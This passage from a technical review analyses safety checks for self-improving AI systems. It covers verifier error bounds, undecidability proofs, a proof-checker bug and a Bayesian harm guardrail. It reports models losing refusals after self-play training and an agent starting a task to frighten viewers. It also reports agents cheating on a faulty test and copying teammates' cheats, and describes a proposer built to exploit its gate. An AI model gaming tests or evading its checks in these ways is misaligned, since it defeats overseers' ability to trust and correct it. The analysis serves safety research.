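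However, the budget doesn't account for how often proposals are unsafe. It adds up fₙ as if every proposal were unsafe and aₙ as if every proposal were safe. If 1% are unsafe, a million rounds contain about 10,000 unsafe proposals, so a developer who tolerates one accepted unsafe change on average can allow f = 0.0001. The best gate then accepts about 3,200 safe changes, up from 87 but still less than 1% of what the sound verifier accepts.

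The comparison depends even more on the assumption that the gate has a fixed amount of evidence about each change. If the gate could average 23 independent measurements, each with a separation of 1, the separation would rise to √23, or about 4.8. It would then accept about 52% of safe changes at the same false acceptance rate, slightly more than the sound verifier accepts. But if the measurements' errors were as correlated as those of the AI judges that Kohli tested, no number of measurements would raise the total above about 800.

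A companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), reports tests of eighteen learned gates on a 240-parameter network that steers a simulated robot. None met both demands. One gate accepted 37% of unsafe changes on average, so its false acceptance rates added up to 183.6 over 500 rounds. Another, which Scrivens retrained every 50 rounds, rejected everything after round 42. These results are weak support for the theorem, because any constant false acceptance rate above zero adds up to an infinite total, and 500 rounds can't show whether a total is finite.

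The separations measured on three other simulated robots, between 0.059 and 0.091, are more informative. At 0.091, the limit for a million rounds falls from 87 to about 1.6, although a gate that uses more than the difference in means might do better.

### A verifier that accepts only nearby changes

Scrivens's example of a sound verifier starts from parameters θ₀ that someone has already shown to be safe by some margin m. For a robot, m could be the shortest distance between its path and any obstacle in a fixed set of scenarios. Suppose also that moving the parameters by a distance d shifts the path by at most L·d. The number L is a *Lipschitz constant*. The verifier accepts new parameters θ if

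distance from θ₀ to θ < m/L

The path then shifts by less than m, so the robot cannot reach an obstacle in those scenarios. The check therefore proves that f is zero without any simulation.

This verifier is a yes/no rule based on one feature, the distance from θ₀. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply to it because no unsafe change is closer than m/L, so safe and unsafe changes no longer overlap everywhere on that feature. The advantage comes from having proved that a region contains nothing unsafe, and any classifier that used the same knowledge would have it too. No program can decide for every possible change whether it is an improvement, so such proofs will cover only some of the safe changes.

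Scrivens tested the method on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 147,456 trainable parameters added. The model counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below 32.6, twice its value of 16.3 after fine-tuning. All 50 points sampled within the accepted distance were safe, and Scrivens reports a true acceptance rate of 0.352.

The zero false acceptance rate depends on L, which Scrivens estimated from 100 random directions and multiplied by five. Random directions could easily miss a rare direction in which the model changes quickly. The test was also a weak check on the estimate. The formula m/L gives a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53, half the length of the parameter vector. Even outside this smaller ball, only 8 of 100 points were unsafe. By the rule of three, 50 safe points show only that less than about 6% of the sampled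 region is unsafe.

The 0.352 figure is also hard to interpret. It is the number of safe points inside the ball divided by the number of safe points in the whole test (50/142), so sampling more points outside the ball would have lowered it without any change to the verifier. In addition, a model with good perplexity can still write malware.

For small control networks, Scrivens replaced the estimates of L with proven values, but the proven radius for the largest network, with 17,408 parameters, was more than 700 times smaller than the estimated one.

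A system that stays inside one ball with a small radius can accept changes forever without getting much better. In the robot experiment, 200 accepted steps improved performance by 2.95% and used 95% of the radius. Scrivens therefore also tried moving the ball. After a series of accepted changes, a full safety check confirms that the new parameters are safe, and they become the centre of the next ball.

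Errors can again add up, because each move relies on a new check and a new estimate of L. With a simulated robot arm that had to avoid obstacles, one of five runs produced 6 false acceptances in 400 checks. When Scrivens fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-7B, a safety check with 10 prompts approved all 42 moves and the final model. In a second run with 50 prompts, the check rejected 20 of 49 candidates and found the final model unsafe. Scrivens takes the similar acceptance rates inside the balls as evidence that the mechanism works with any safety check. The results also show that the mechanism can't make up for a weak check, because the ball extends a model's safety verdict to its neighbours even when that verdict is wrong.

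### Changes that are harmful only in combination

Two changes that are safe separately can cause harm together, even if the check on each change is sound. A union bound over individual changes does not cover such cases, because no single round contains a harmful change.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, looked for updates that are safe separately but unsafe together in agents that update their own memory, prompts, skills and tools. For example, one update might add Bob to a group with access to the company's bank accounts, while another adds a new account to the list the group can access. Either is acceptable alone, but together they give Bob access to an account he shouldn't have. The researchers kept only pairs in which the original agent was safe and each update was safe and useful by itself. Together, the updates caused a safety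 violation in 22 of 157 pairs on one benchmark, 2 of 11 on another and 19 of 1,243 on a third. The researchers also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe even though every pair within them was safe.

To cover these cases, the union bound needs an extra term for every pair, every set of three and so on. A hundred accepted updates form 4,950 pairs. At the lowest of the three rates, 1.5%, about 76 of those pairs would be unsafe. The benchmarks tested updates relevant to the same request, so the rate for arbitrary pairs is probably lower, but the number of pairs still grows with the square of the number of updates.

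Zhang and colleagues use a monitor that checks a combination of updates only when an agent is about to act on them together, instead of checking every combination in advance. The monitor reduced the failure rate to at most 1.27% on each benchmark while checking 20% to 34% of the agent's proposed actions.

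## Measured safety of models trained on tasks they wrote

The bounds so far limit which tasks or changes get past a verifier. Researchers can also measure how training changes a model's behaviour by sending it harmful requests before and after. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) did this for three systems that train on generated tasks. They use "misevolution" to mean unintended harm from a system's efforts to improve itself.

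### The models and the tests

Shao and colleagues mostly tested models that other researchers had trained and released. Four were Absolute Zero models, trained from the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Base and Coder versions of Qwen2.5. The fifth, from AgentGen, was trained from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. AgentGen uses a language model to generate simulated environments and planning tasks set in them. The sixth was SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen. A separate "curriculum generator" writes SEAgent's tasks and makes them harder as the agent improves.

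| Test | Content | How the judge decides | Systems tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 harmful requests | A classifier built on Llama 2 13B labels each reply safe or unsafe | Absolute Zero |
| SALAD-Bench | About 21,300 harmful questions | MD-Judge, a model trained for this benchmark, labels each reply | Absolute Zero |
| HEx-PHI | 300 harmful instructions | GPT-4.1 gives a score from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as unsafe | Absolute Zero |
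| RedCode-Gen | 160 requests for malicious code | GPT-4o gives a score from 0 to 10, and only a 0 counts as a refusal | Absolute Zero, Coder versions |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2,000 cases in 349 interactive environments | ShieldAgent, another trained judge, labels the agent's actions | AgentGen |
| RiOSWorld | 140 computer tasks in ten risk categories | Fixed rules detect completed unsafe actions, and GPT-4o judges intentions | SEAgent |

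On HEx-PHI, a reply with explicitly prohibited content can get a 4 and still count as safe. A model's safety score could therefore fall because it follows instructions more fully, even if it is no more willing to help with harm. RedCode-Gen's refusal rate comes closer to measuring willingness, because even useless code counts as a failure to refuse.

### Scores before and after training

Each cell shows the percentage of safe replies, or of refusals for RedCode-Gen, before and after Absolute Zero training.

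| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Base | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| 14B Base | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| 7B Coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| 14B Coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All fourteen safety scores fell after training. Some of the drops could be due to chance, such as the 7B Base model's 2.7-point drop on HEx-PHI, which amounts to eight requests. SALAD-Bench has enough questions that the drops of 5.7 to 9.4 points there are far too large to be chance. The largest drop was on RedCode-Gen, where the 7B Coder model refused 50 of the 160 requests before training and one afterwards.

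None of these models was very safe before training. The 7B Base model already gave unsafe replies to more than a third of the HarmBench requests.

AgentGen's safe rate on Agent-SafetyBench also fell. SEAgent completed unsafe actions in 39.5% of RiOSWorld tasks before training and 55.3% after. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on tasks with phishing websites, but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out. Each category has only about 14 tasks, so the overall figure is more reliable than either of these.

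Part of SEAgent's rise may come from greater skill, since training also made it much better at ordinary computer tasks. But GPT-4o judged that its unsafe intentions had also increased in most categories. In one example, a user asked the agent to insert a horrific picture into a normal video to frighten viewers on social media. The original agent refused, while the trained one opened an image editor and started the task.

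To see when the decline happens, Shao and colleagues ran Absolute Zero themselves on the 7B Base and Coder models for 200 steps and measured the HarmBench safe rate every 10 steps. The smoothed curves trend clearly downward, and they conclude that each step of self-improvement contributes to the loss. The curves support a gradual decline but can't show the effect of a single step. The released 7B models gave 18 and 28 more unsafe replies than their starting models. Spread over 20 measurements, an increase of that size is about one more unsafe reply from each measurement to the next.

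### Less safe behaviour from harmless tasks

Absolute Zero trained its models on coding exercises, and AgentGen trained its models on planning exercises. Shao and colleagues also inspected the problems and solutions the 7B Coder model produced during self-play. They found ordinary coding tasks and nothing explicitly unsafe, so the decline probably did not come from harmful tasks, or from a proposer favoring tasks the solver tended to refuse.

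If that inspection was right, a perfect filter for harmful tasks would have accepted the whole dataset, and the model's safe rate on HarmBench would still have fallen by 7 points. The probability that a task is harmful and accepted, pf, would have been zero throughout. Limiting harmful tasks, however strictly, therefore doesn't by itself limit harmful behaviour.

The individual tasks don't count as harmful by definition, because even a fully informed overseer who knew about the decline would have no reason to object to any particular exercise in sorting lists. Such an overseer might have refused to allow the training, but the objection would be to using thousands of these exercises with a certain training method on a certain model. This harm comes from the training run as a whole, so a verifier that judges one task at a time can't detect it, and the rates p and f don't describe it.

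Stored experience can have a similar effect. SE-Agent, a coding agent using Qwen3-Coder-480B, refused 99.4% of the RedCode-Gen requests at first but only 54.4% once its memory held strategies from earlier software tasks. This experiment involved no self-written training tasks and did not change the model's parameters. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) likewise found that adding more stored examples consistently made agents less safe, even when each example was harmless. Including examples of refusals reduced the unsafe behaviour but also made agents refuse harmless requests.

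### The missing comparison with human-written tasks

Shao and colleagues did not give any model equal training on human-written tasks, so their results can't show that self-written tasks in particular caused refusals to weaken. Any long course of training on code might weaken refusals by the same amount. Shao and colleagues cite work by Qi and others in which fine-tuning on harmless data eroded models' safety training.

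A suitable experiment would train the same starting model with the same algorithm and number of updates, but on human-written problems. Zhao and colleagues had compared Absolute Zero with models trained on human-chosen problems, so a partial version would have been easy to run using those models.

Shao and colleagues did vary the training method. They fine-tuned the original 7B Coder model on the correct solutions it had produced during self-play. The safe rate fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after self-play. They suggest that optimisation pressure may be a main cause. The result also shows that the safe rate can fall without the self-play rewards, since imitating correct answers to harmless problems lowered it more than twice as much as self-play did.

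A later study found larger losses in models that were safer to begin with. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) trained small instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 for 500 steps with either Absolute Zero or EVOL-RL, which they describe as training on self-generated mathematics problems. Under both methods, the models' refusal rate on 520 harmful requests fell from 96–99% to about 70–75%, with most of the drop in the first 200 steps. The researchers expect longer training to reduce refusals further, although refusal rates levelled off towards the end of their experiments. They had no control group trained on human-written problems either.

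### Limiting the change in behaviour directly

If harmless tasks can make a model less safe, a developer needs to limit the model as well as its tasks. Shao and colleagues tried to repair the damage afterwards by training the 7B Base Absolute Zero model on 1,000 examples of safe replies. Its HarmBench safe rate rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64.0%.

Liu and colleagues instead tried to prevent the loss during training. They broke the model's internal activity down into many features, found the 1.2% to 1.8% that contributed most to refusals, and penalised any change in those. Refusals of harmful requests stayed above 95%, and the models' ability improved as much as it did without the penalty. A more conventional penalty, based on a separate model's safety scores for replies, prevented only part of the loss and slowed the improvement. Protecting the features also had a drawback,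 which was that the models refused some harmless requests. In tests of different penalty strengths, the setting that Liu and colleagues preferred for Llama kept these refusals below 18%, which could still mean refusing one in six harmless requests.

They also state a bound on behaviour rather than on tasks. If the measured change in the protected features is at most ε, the average probability of refusing a harmful request changes by at most

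C√ε

where C is a constant that depends on the model and on the number of protected features. This needs a stronger premise than they acknowledge. Training could hold the protected features exactly still and change refusals through the rest of the model, so the bound holds only if refusals depend on nothing else. Their own experiment casts doubt on that. When they switched the protected features off in the Llama model, refusals fell from 96.2% to 48.7%, so about half of the refusals survived without them.

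A developer can also use a verifier that checks updates instead of tasks. Shao and colleagues recommend running a set of safety tests on every modified component before it goes into use. Their 200-step run suggests that these tests should compare each version with the original model, which would reveal a gradual decline. At about one extra unsafe reply per ten steps, each version would look nearly as safe as the one before it, so tests that compared only consecutive versions could approve the entire decline. Feng and colleagues called this same gradual loss bio-creep in medical software.

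### How often proposers write harmful tasks

The inspection by Shao and colleagues is the closest thing to a measurement of the harmful proposal rate p in Absolute Zero, but it is a rough one because they don't report how many tasks they read or what criteria they used. By the rule of three, finding no harmful tasks in a random sample of 300 would show only that p is below about 1%. They also looked for *explicitly* unsafe content, so they could have missed a function that disguises malware but looks like a text manipulation exercise.

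A limited search found no 2026 studies that directly measure the harmfulness of self-proposed training tasks. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) instead tracks whether the generated problems are valid and whether they collapse into a single family of programs.

The question matters more as self-play moves beyond code. In *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a "Challenger" reads Wikipedia articles and writes open-ended tasks, such as planning and essay writing, which a "Solver" attempts using a search tool. A frozen copy of the original model serves as the verifier. It checks that each task refers to things the Solver can identify and relates to the source article, then writes criteria for grading the answers. Neither of the two checks that the paper describes concerns harm. A well-sourced request to plan a poisoning could pass both, so the checks may have a Youden's index close to zero for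 harmful tasks.

Their results do show that a filter can shape what a proposer writes. A task that fails the checks earns no reward for difficulty. When the researchers removed the checks, the Challenger drifted towards generic tasks unrelated to the articles. A check for harm at the same point would presumably also influence what the Challenger writes.

Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, survey the risks of self-play and propose safeguards. They distinguish risks that arise inside the self-play loop, such as majority votes that reinforce a wrong answer, from outside attacks, such as poisoned data or a manipulated judge. Their example of unsafe reasoning, the "uh-oh moment", comes from Absolute Zero, so it adds no new evidence on how common such reasoning is. They had several models generate 1,000 queries with each of a range of prompting methods,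 but measured how varied the queries were, not how many were harmful. They also propose having a second evaluator rescore a random sample of each batch and withholding the batch if the scores differ too much. This could catch a manipulated judge, but not errors that both evaluators make.

### When a rejected cheat still spreads

A verifier's rejection may also fail to stop bad behaviour if other agents can see what it rejected. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, most of them using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Vaid told agents not to write code specially to pass the tests, and to stop and explain if a task was impossible. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

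When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, where an automatic check had marked those that passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, a false acceptance rate of 0.6%. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats (34%) went on to cheat too.

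That figure doesn't show how much of the cheating came from seeing the rejected code. In another experiment, 33% of team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and that sentence alone seems to have encouraged cheating. Agents that read it cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for agents that didn't.

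Experiments that changed only the label on a cheat give clearer evidence. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat provides both permission and a working method, and that a rejection withdraws only the permission. A warning from an honest agent worked better if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82% when it was already marked as accepted.

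The effect varied by model and by setting. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

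Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop it from spreading. Absolute Zero already keeps rejected proposals out of its collection of examples, so the greater risk there is a harmful task that the check accepts. Vaid kept the agents' parameters fixed in all experiments, and it is still unknown whether training on an accepted cheat would cause lasting misbehaviour.

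## What no automatic checker can decide

The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiment approved only one cheat in 172, and a better program might have caught that one too. Computability theory, the study of which questions a program can answer, limits how far such improvement can go. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, implies that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program ever outputs a forbidden message. The same is true of any property that depends only on what a program computes, provided some programs have it and others don't.

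Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, applied this kind of result to systems that propose changes to themselves.

### A gate that must always answer

In this model, an agent is a program p and a proposed update is another program q. A *gate* is a program that reads both and returns accept or reject, and it must halt on every input. The *true score* measures how good an agent is. It can depend on everything the agent would ever do, so there may be no program that computes it. An update is an improvement if its true score is higher than the current agent's.

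A gate is *sound* if it accepts only improvements and *complete* if it accepts every improvement. If non-improvements take the place of harmful tasks, soundness means f = 0 and completeness means a = 1, no matter what writes the updates.

Moser and colleagues proved that no gate is both. Their proof uses a very simple true score, which is 1 if a program given the input 0 eventually halts and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. For any gate, there is a program q that works as follows:

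1. Run the gate on the pair (p, q).
2. If the gate accepts, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects, output 1.

If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0, so the gate has approved a non-improvement. If it rejects q, then q scores 1, so the gate has blocked an improvement. Step 1 requires q to use its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists.

The same construction works for any true score that depends only on what a program computes and takes at least two values. One example is a score of 1 if the program never produces a harmful output and 0 otherwise. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that, for a fixed p, their theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their proof adds an explicit q, a simple model of a proposer that exploits its knowledge of the gate.

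Hiding the gate's code can stop a proposer from constructing q, but q still exists, and a proposer that sees enough of the gate's verdicts may learn to predict them. The theorem covers only gates that are purely programs, so it leaves open whether a gate that consults a person would do better.

### Searching for an improvement and using randomness

A developer might not need a verdict on every update if a program could find one good update. Moser and colleagues therefore consider a *searcher*, which receives p and the code of a program that lists proposals. It must return an improvement if the list contains one, and it must never return a listed proposal that is not an improvement.

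This is also impossible. Take a list whose first entry, q, outputs 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 otherwise, and whose other entries are all copies of p. If the searcher picks q, then q outputs 0 and is not an improvement. A copy of p is not an improvement either. If the searcher returns nothing, q outputs 1, so the searcher has missed an improvement.

In the unrestricted setting, even a gate that tosses coins cannot keep its error rate at or below one third on every pair. Suppose one could. Because such a gate always halts, an ordinary program could try every possible sequence of tosses, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept if it was at least one half. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which cannot exist.

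The argument also rules out much weaker guarantees. Suppose a gate accepted every improvement with probability at least a and every other update with probability at most f, where a is greater than f. Comparing its exact acceptance probability with a threshold between f and a would again give a perfect gate, which is impossible. So no gate can guarantee a fixed Youden's index (a − f) above zero across all inputs, and a gate that ignores the update and tosses a coin achieves zero.

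### What a time limit restores

These proofs need programs that can run for any length of time. Moser and colleagues recover a guarantee by stopping each program after T steps, considering only a fixed number of proposals, and limiting the time spent generating each one. The *measured score* is 1 if a program outputs 1 within T steps. The searcher runs every proposal and returns the first whose measured score beats the current agent's.

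The earlier trick fails here because q would have to run the whole search inside itself. That takes more than T steps, so q runs out of time and scores 0.

But the guarantee covers only the measured score. Moser and colleagues proved that a series of updates can raise the measured score every time while lowering the true one. For example, an agent might face six tasks with a time limit. At first it solves all six, but too slowly for any to count toward the measured score. Each update then makes it fast on one task and wrong on another.

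| Version | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A gate that makes no errors about the measured score accepts all three updates, and the example involves no attempt to deceive it. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger limit, which would show that version 0 was the best.

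The loss is limited in this example because a task solved in time also counts towards the true score, so the true score can't fall below the measured one. But a single update can lower it to that limit. If the updated agent solved one task quickly and failed the other five, the measured score would rise from 0 to 1 and the true score would fall from 6 to 1. A reward model or an AI judge doesn't guarantee this limit, because either may give a high score to a bad answer.

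### Overseers that are too weak or too strong

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, concludes much more broadly that scalable oversight methods such as debate and amplification lie on a spectrum with "no safe interior". In this argument, an overseer weaker than the system it checks sees only part of the system's behaviour, so a violation can occur in the part it doesn't see. An overseer strong enough to see everything must itself be a general system that modifies itself, so it needs its own overseer, and so on without end.

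The argument about weak overseers assumes that the overseer judges a system only by its behaviour on a finite set of inputs chosen in advance. Under that assumption, a system can behave well on those inputs and badly on all others. But an overseer can also draw test inputs at random after the system is finished. If it finds no violations, it can use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on how common they are, although it could still miss violations triggered only by rare inputs.

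The assumption that an overseer sees only a fixed sample of a system's behaviour excludes reading the system's code or checking a proof about it, which an overseer may be able to do. A simple program can check a proof that it could never have found, and interactive proofs let it check claims by questioning a stronger system. An overseer can therefore be less capable than a system without being limited to a fixed sample of its behaviour.

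The argument about strong overseers assumes that every overseer has unlimited memory and keeps rewriting itself by a rule that makes at least one safe program unsafe. Developers can keep the verifier fixed instead. Absolute Zero uses an ordinary Python interpreter, and SCOPE uses a frozen copy of the original model. The theorem about an endless series of overseers doesn't apply to a fixed verifier, though freezing a verifier doesn't make it accurate.

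The theorem also does not rule out a proof that one specific overseer works. Undecidability means only that no single algorithm answers a question correctly for every program in an infinite class. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that safety is decidable for a fixed finite system, and that whether a deployed system ever fails is an empirical question.

Gumbau Mezquita also claims that, under the theorem's conditions, no algorithm can tell whether a program known to be safe will still be safe after its next rewrite. The paper's example contradicts this. It defines a program as "safe" if it gives an answer on every input, and each rewrite removes every answer except the one for input 0. Rewritten programs are therefore never safe, so an algorithm can predict this correctly by always answering "unsafe". The claim holds for some other rewrite rules, such as one that lets the current program specify any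 program as its successor.

A developer can choose a more restrictive rule. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) emphasise that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs and that people can still build systems with proven properties. One of their designs stops the model after a fixed number of steps and passes its output to a judge program. If the judge rejects the output, the system returns a standard one that the judge accepts. The system would therefore satisfy the judge even if the model inside never stopped changing. This contradicts Gumbau Mezquita's view that a system's safety can be certified to last only if the system has stopped changing what it computes. But the guarantee is only as good as the judge, which may itself be a weak verifier.

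### Checking the checker

Even a frozen verifier needs to be verified. Melo and colleagues note that checking a finite computer exhaustively takes a much larger computer, which would need an even larger one to check it. Proofs can avoid this growth because a small program can check a proof about a large one, though the small program must still be correct.

Lean, the proof checker that CompassPlay used, had a bug of this kind in 2026. In July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the error to a missing check in Lean's kernel, the part that makes the final decision on a proof. A week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker, also accepted the proof, because an unrelated bug made it allow the expression that Lean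 had failed to inspect.

The formula for independent checkers, fᵏ, applies only when proofs are produced without regard to the checkers' bugs. It can make such a double failure look too unlikely when a proposer searches for a proof that both checkers accept, because the proposer needs to find only one.

Lean's developers released a fix for the kernel and later added more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, which comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction. Anthropic's Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under close human supervision. The official Lean kernel checked the proof, which assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent. A bug in Lean's compiler could still make con-leche give wrong answers, so one of the developers used AI to translate it into Rust and proved that the translation follows the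 same algorithm.

This chain of checks ends after a few steps, where users have to assume that set theory is consistent, that the official kernel checked one particular proof correctly, and that two compilers don't share a bug. None of these assumptions requires an overseer more capable than the previous overseer. Like the Python check in Absolute Zero, the chain checks only for validity, not harm.

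### Worst cases and the proposer in use

A gate can always stay sound by rejecting whatever it cannot verify. Moser and colleagues describe one that accepts an update only if it comes with a proof of improvement that a reliable proof checker verifies. This gate rejects q, so q outputs 1 and the gate has only missed an improvement. A harmful-task filter can therefore have a false acceptance rate of zero despite undecidability, but it cannot combine f = 0 with a = 1 on every input.

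Any gate this cautious misses infinitely many improvements. Proving that q improves on p requires showing that p scores 0, which may mean showing that p runs forever, and no program can list all the programs that run forever. This argument doesn't establish what share of useful updates the gate would miss in practice. Scrivens's statistical limits on gates come instead from overlap between the features of safe and unsafe changes.

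Rice's theorem also requires the property to depend only on what a program computes. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that the theorem can't in general settle whether a machine has a trait such as being contained or moral. Whether a task is harmful may also fall outside the theorem, because two programs can compute the same function while only one has comments that teach the reader something dangerous. This doesn't make harmfulness any easier to determine.

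For real language models, the obstacle is usually the amount of computation. Melo and colleagues point out that if a model always halts and its input has L bits, a program could in principle test all 2^L inputs. A prompt of 100 characters at 8 bits each allows 2⁸⁰⁰ possibilities, a number with 241 digits. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied transformers, the architecture behind most language models, in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*. They found that whether any input produces a given kind of result is undecidable for an idealised transformer but decidable when its arithmetic has a fixed width. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) proved that a similar question for a simplified transformer takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, under standard assumptions.

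Worst cases may be rare. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, showed that, for one common model of a computer, an algorithm can decide whether a program halts for nearly all programs, but that is because most programs in that model soon run off the end of the memory tape. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, showed that, for programming languages about as concise as any language can be, some fixed error rate above zero is exceeded by every algorithm, even a randomized one, at infinitely many program lengths.

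Both results count all programs up to a given size equally, and no proposer writes tasks that way. If D(x) is the probability that a proposer writes the harmful task x, given that it writes a harmful one, and f(x) is the probability that the verifier accepts x, then

f = Σ D(x) f(x)

The impossibility theorems apply to guarantees on f(x) that hold for every x, and therefore for every possible proposer. A developer can still use labelled samples to measure f for the proposer in use, but the measurement no longer holds if training shifts D towards tasks that the verifier wrongly accepts.

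## Bounding harm with a cautious Bayesian posterior

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes calculating, just before a system acts, an upper limit on the probability that the action will cause harm. A *guardrail*, a program that screens actions, can then block the action if the limit is too high. Instead of a measured error rate, the method needs a set of possible explanations of the world, one of which must be correct.

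### The committee and its most worried member

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a committee of wise people. Each member has a theory of the world, all the theories fit the available data equally well, and one unknown member is right. Each member estimates the probability that a proposed action causes harm. The average estimate is too low if the correct member is in a worried minority. The highest estimate is always a safe upper limit, because the correct member's estimate can't exceed it.

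Real theories are not equally plausible, and someone can always invent one that predicts disaster. The method therefore weights them. A *theory* is a probability distribution over everything the system might observe. Its *prior* is its weight before any data, and its *posterior* is its weight afterwards:

posterior ∝ prior × probability that the theory gave to the observed data

The variable H equals 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise. Each theory assigns a probability to H = 1, given the action and the history. The aim is to bound the probability of harm under the true theory without knowing which theory is true.

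### Independent observations

If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the posterior of the true theory approaches 1 as they accumulate, so from some point on no other theory has a higher posterior. The guardrail can then find the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm, and use that theory's prediction as an upper bound on harm. Because this theory's posterior is no higher than the true theory's, its product can be the largest only if it predicts at least as much harm as the true theory does.

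The theorem doesn't show how to tell when that point has arrived. Independence is also unrealistic in self-play.

### Why the true theory rarely loses its weight

Without independence, the true theory's posterior may never approach 1, but it is unlikely to fall very far. Suppose a coin is fair and the only rival theory gives heads a probability of 90%. Heads multiplies the odds against the true theory by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and tails multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Each happens half the time, so the average multiplier is 1. The same holds for any rival, because the true theory's probabilities cancel:

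Σ p(z) × q(z)/p(z) = Σ q(z) ≤ 1

p(z) is the probability of observation z under the true theory, q(z) is its probability under the rival, and the sum covers the observations possible under the true theory. The inverse of the true theory's posterior equals 1 plus the odds against that theory, so the inverse never rises on average.

In 1939, Jean Ville published an inequality for quantities that are never negative and never rise on average. The chance that such a quantity ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price. If a share that never gains on average had more than a 5% chance of someday reaching 20 times its price, an investor could profit by buying it and waiting. Applying the inequality to the inverse of the true theory's posterior shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior never falls below δ times its prior.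 For a prior of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that floor is 0.005.

The harm bound follows directly. The true theory is one of the candidates, so the largest product of posterior and predicted harm is at least as large as the true theory's product. Dividing by the floor gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and at every step of the run,

true harm probability ≤ largest value of posterior × predicted harm / (δ × prior of the true theory)

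Here is a hypothetical action with four candidate theories, where the true one has a prior of 0.1 and δ = 0.05:

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted harm | Posterior × predicted harm / 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.089 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

The limit is 0.6, which comes from theory C. The average prediction, weighted by posterior, is only 0.0057.

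A sharper version drops implausible theories and takes the highest harm prediction among the rest. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and those ranked above it. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays in the set throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ. With α = 0.004, the guardrail drops theory D, and the limit becomes theory C's prediction of 0.3. Dropping D is reasonable because, if D were true, the probability of its posterior falling from 0.1 to 0.001 would be at most 1%.

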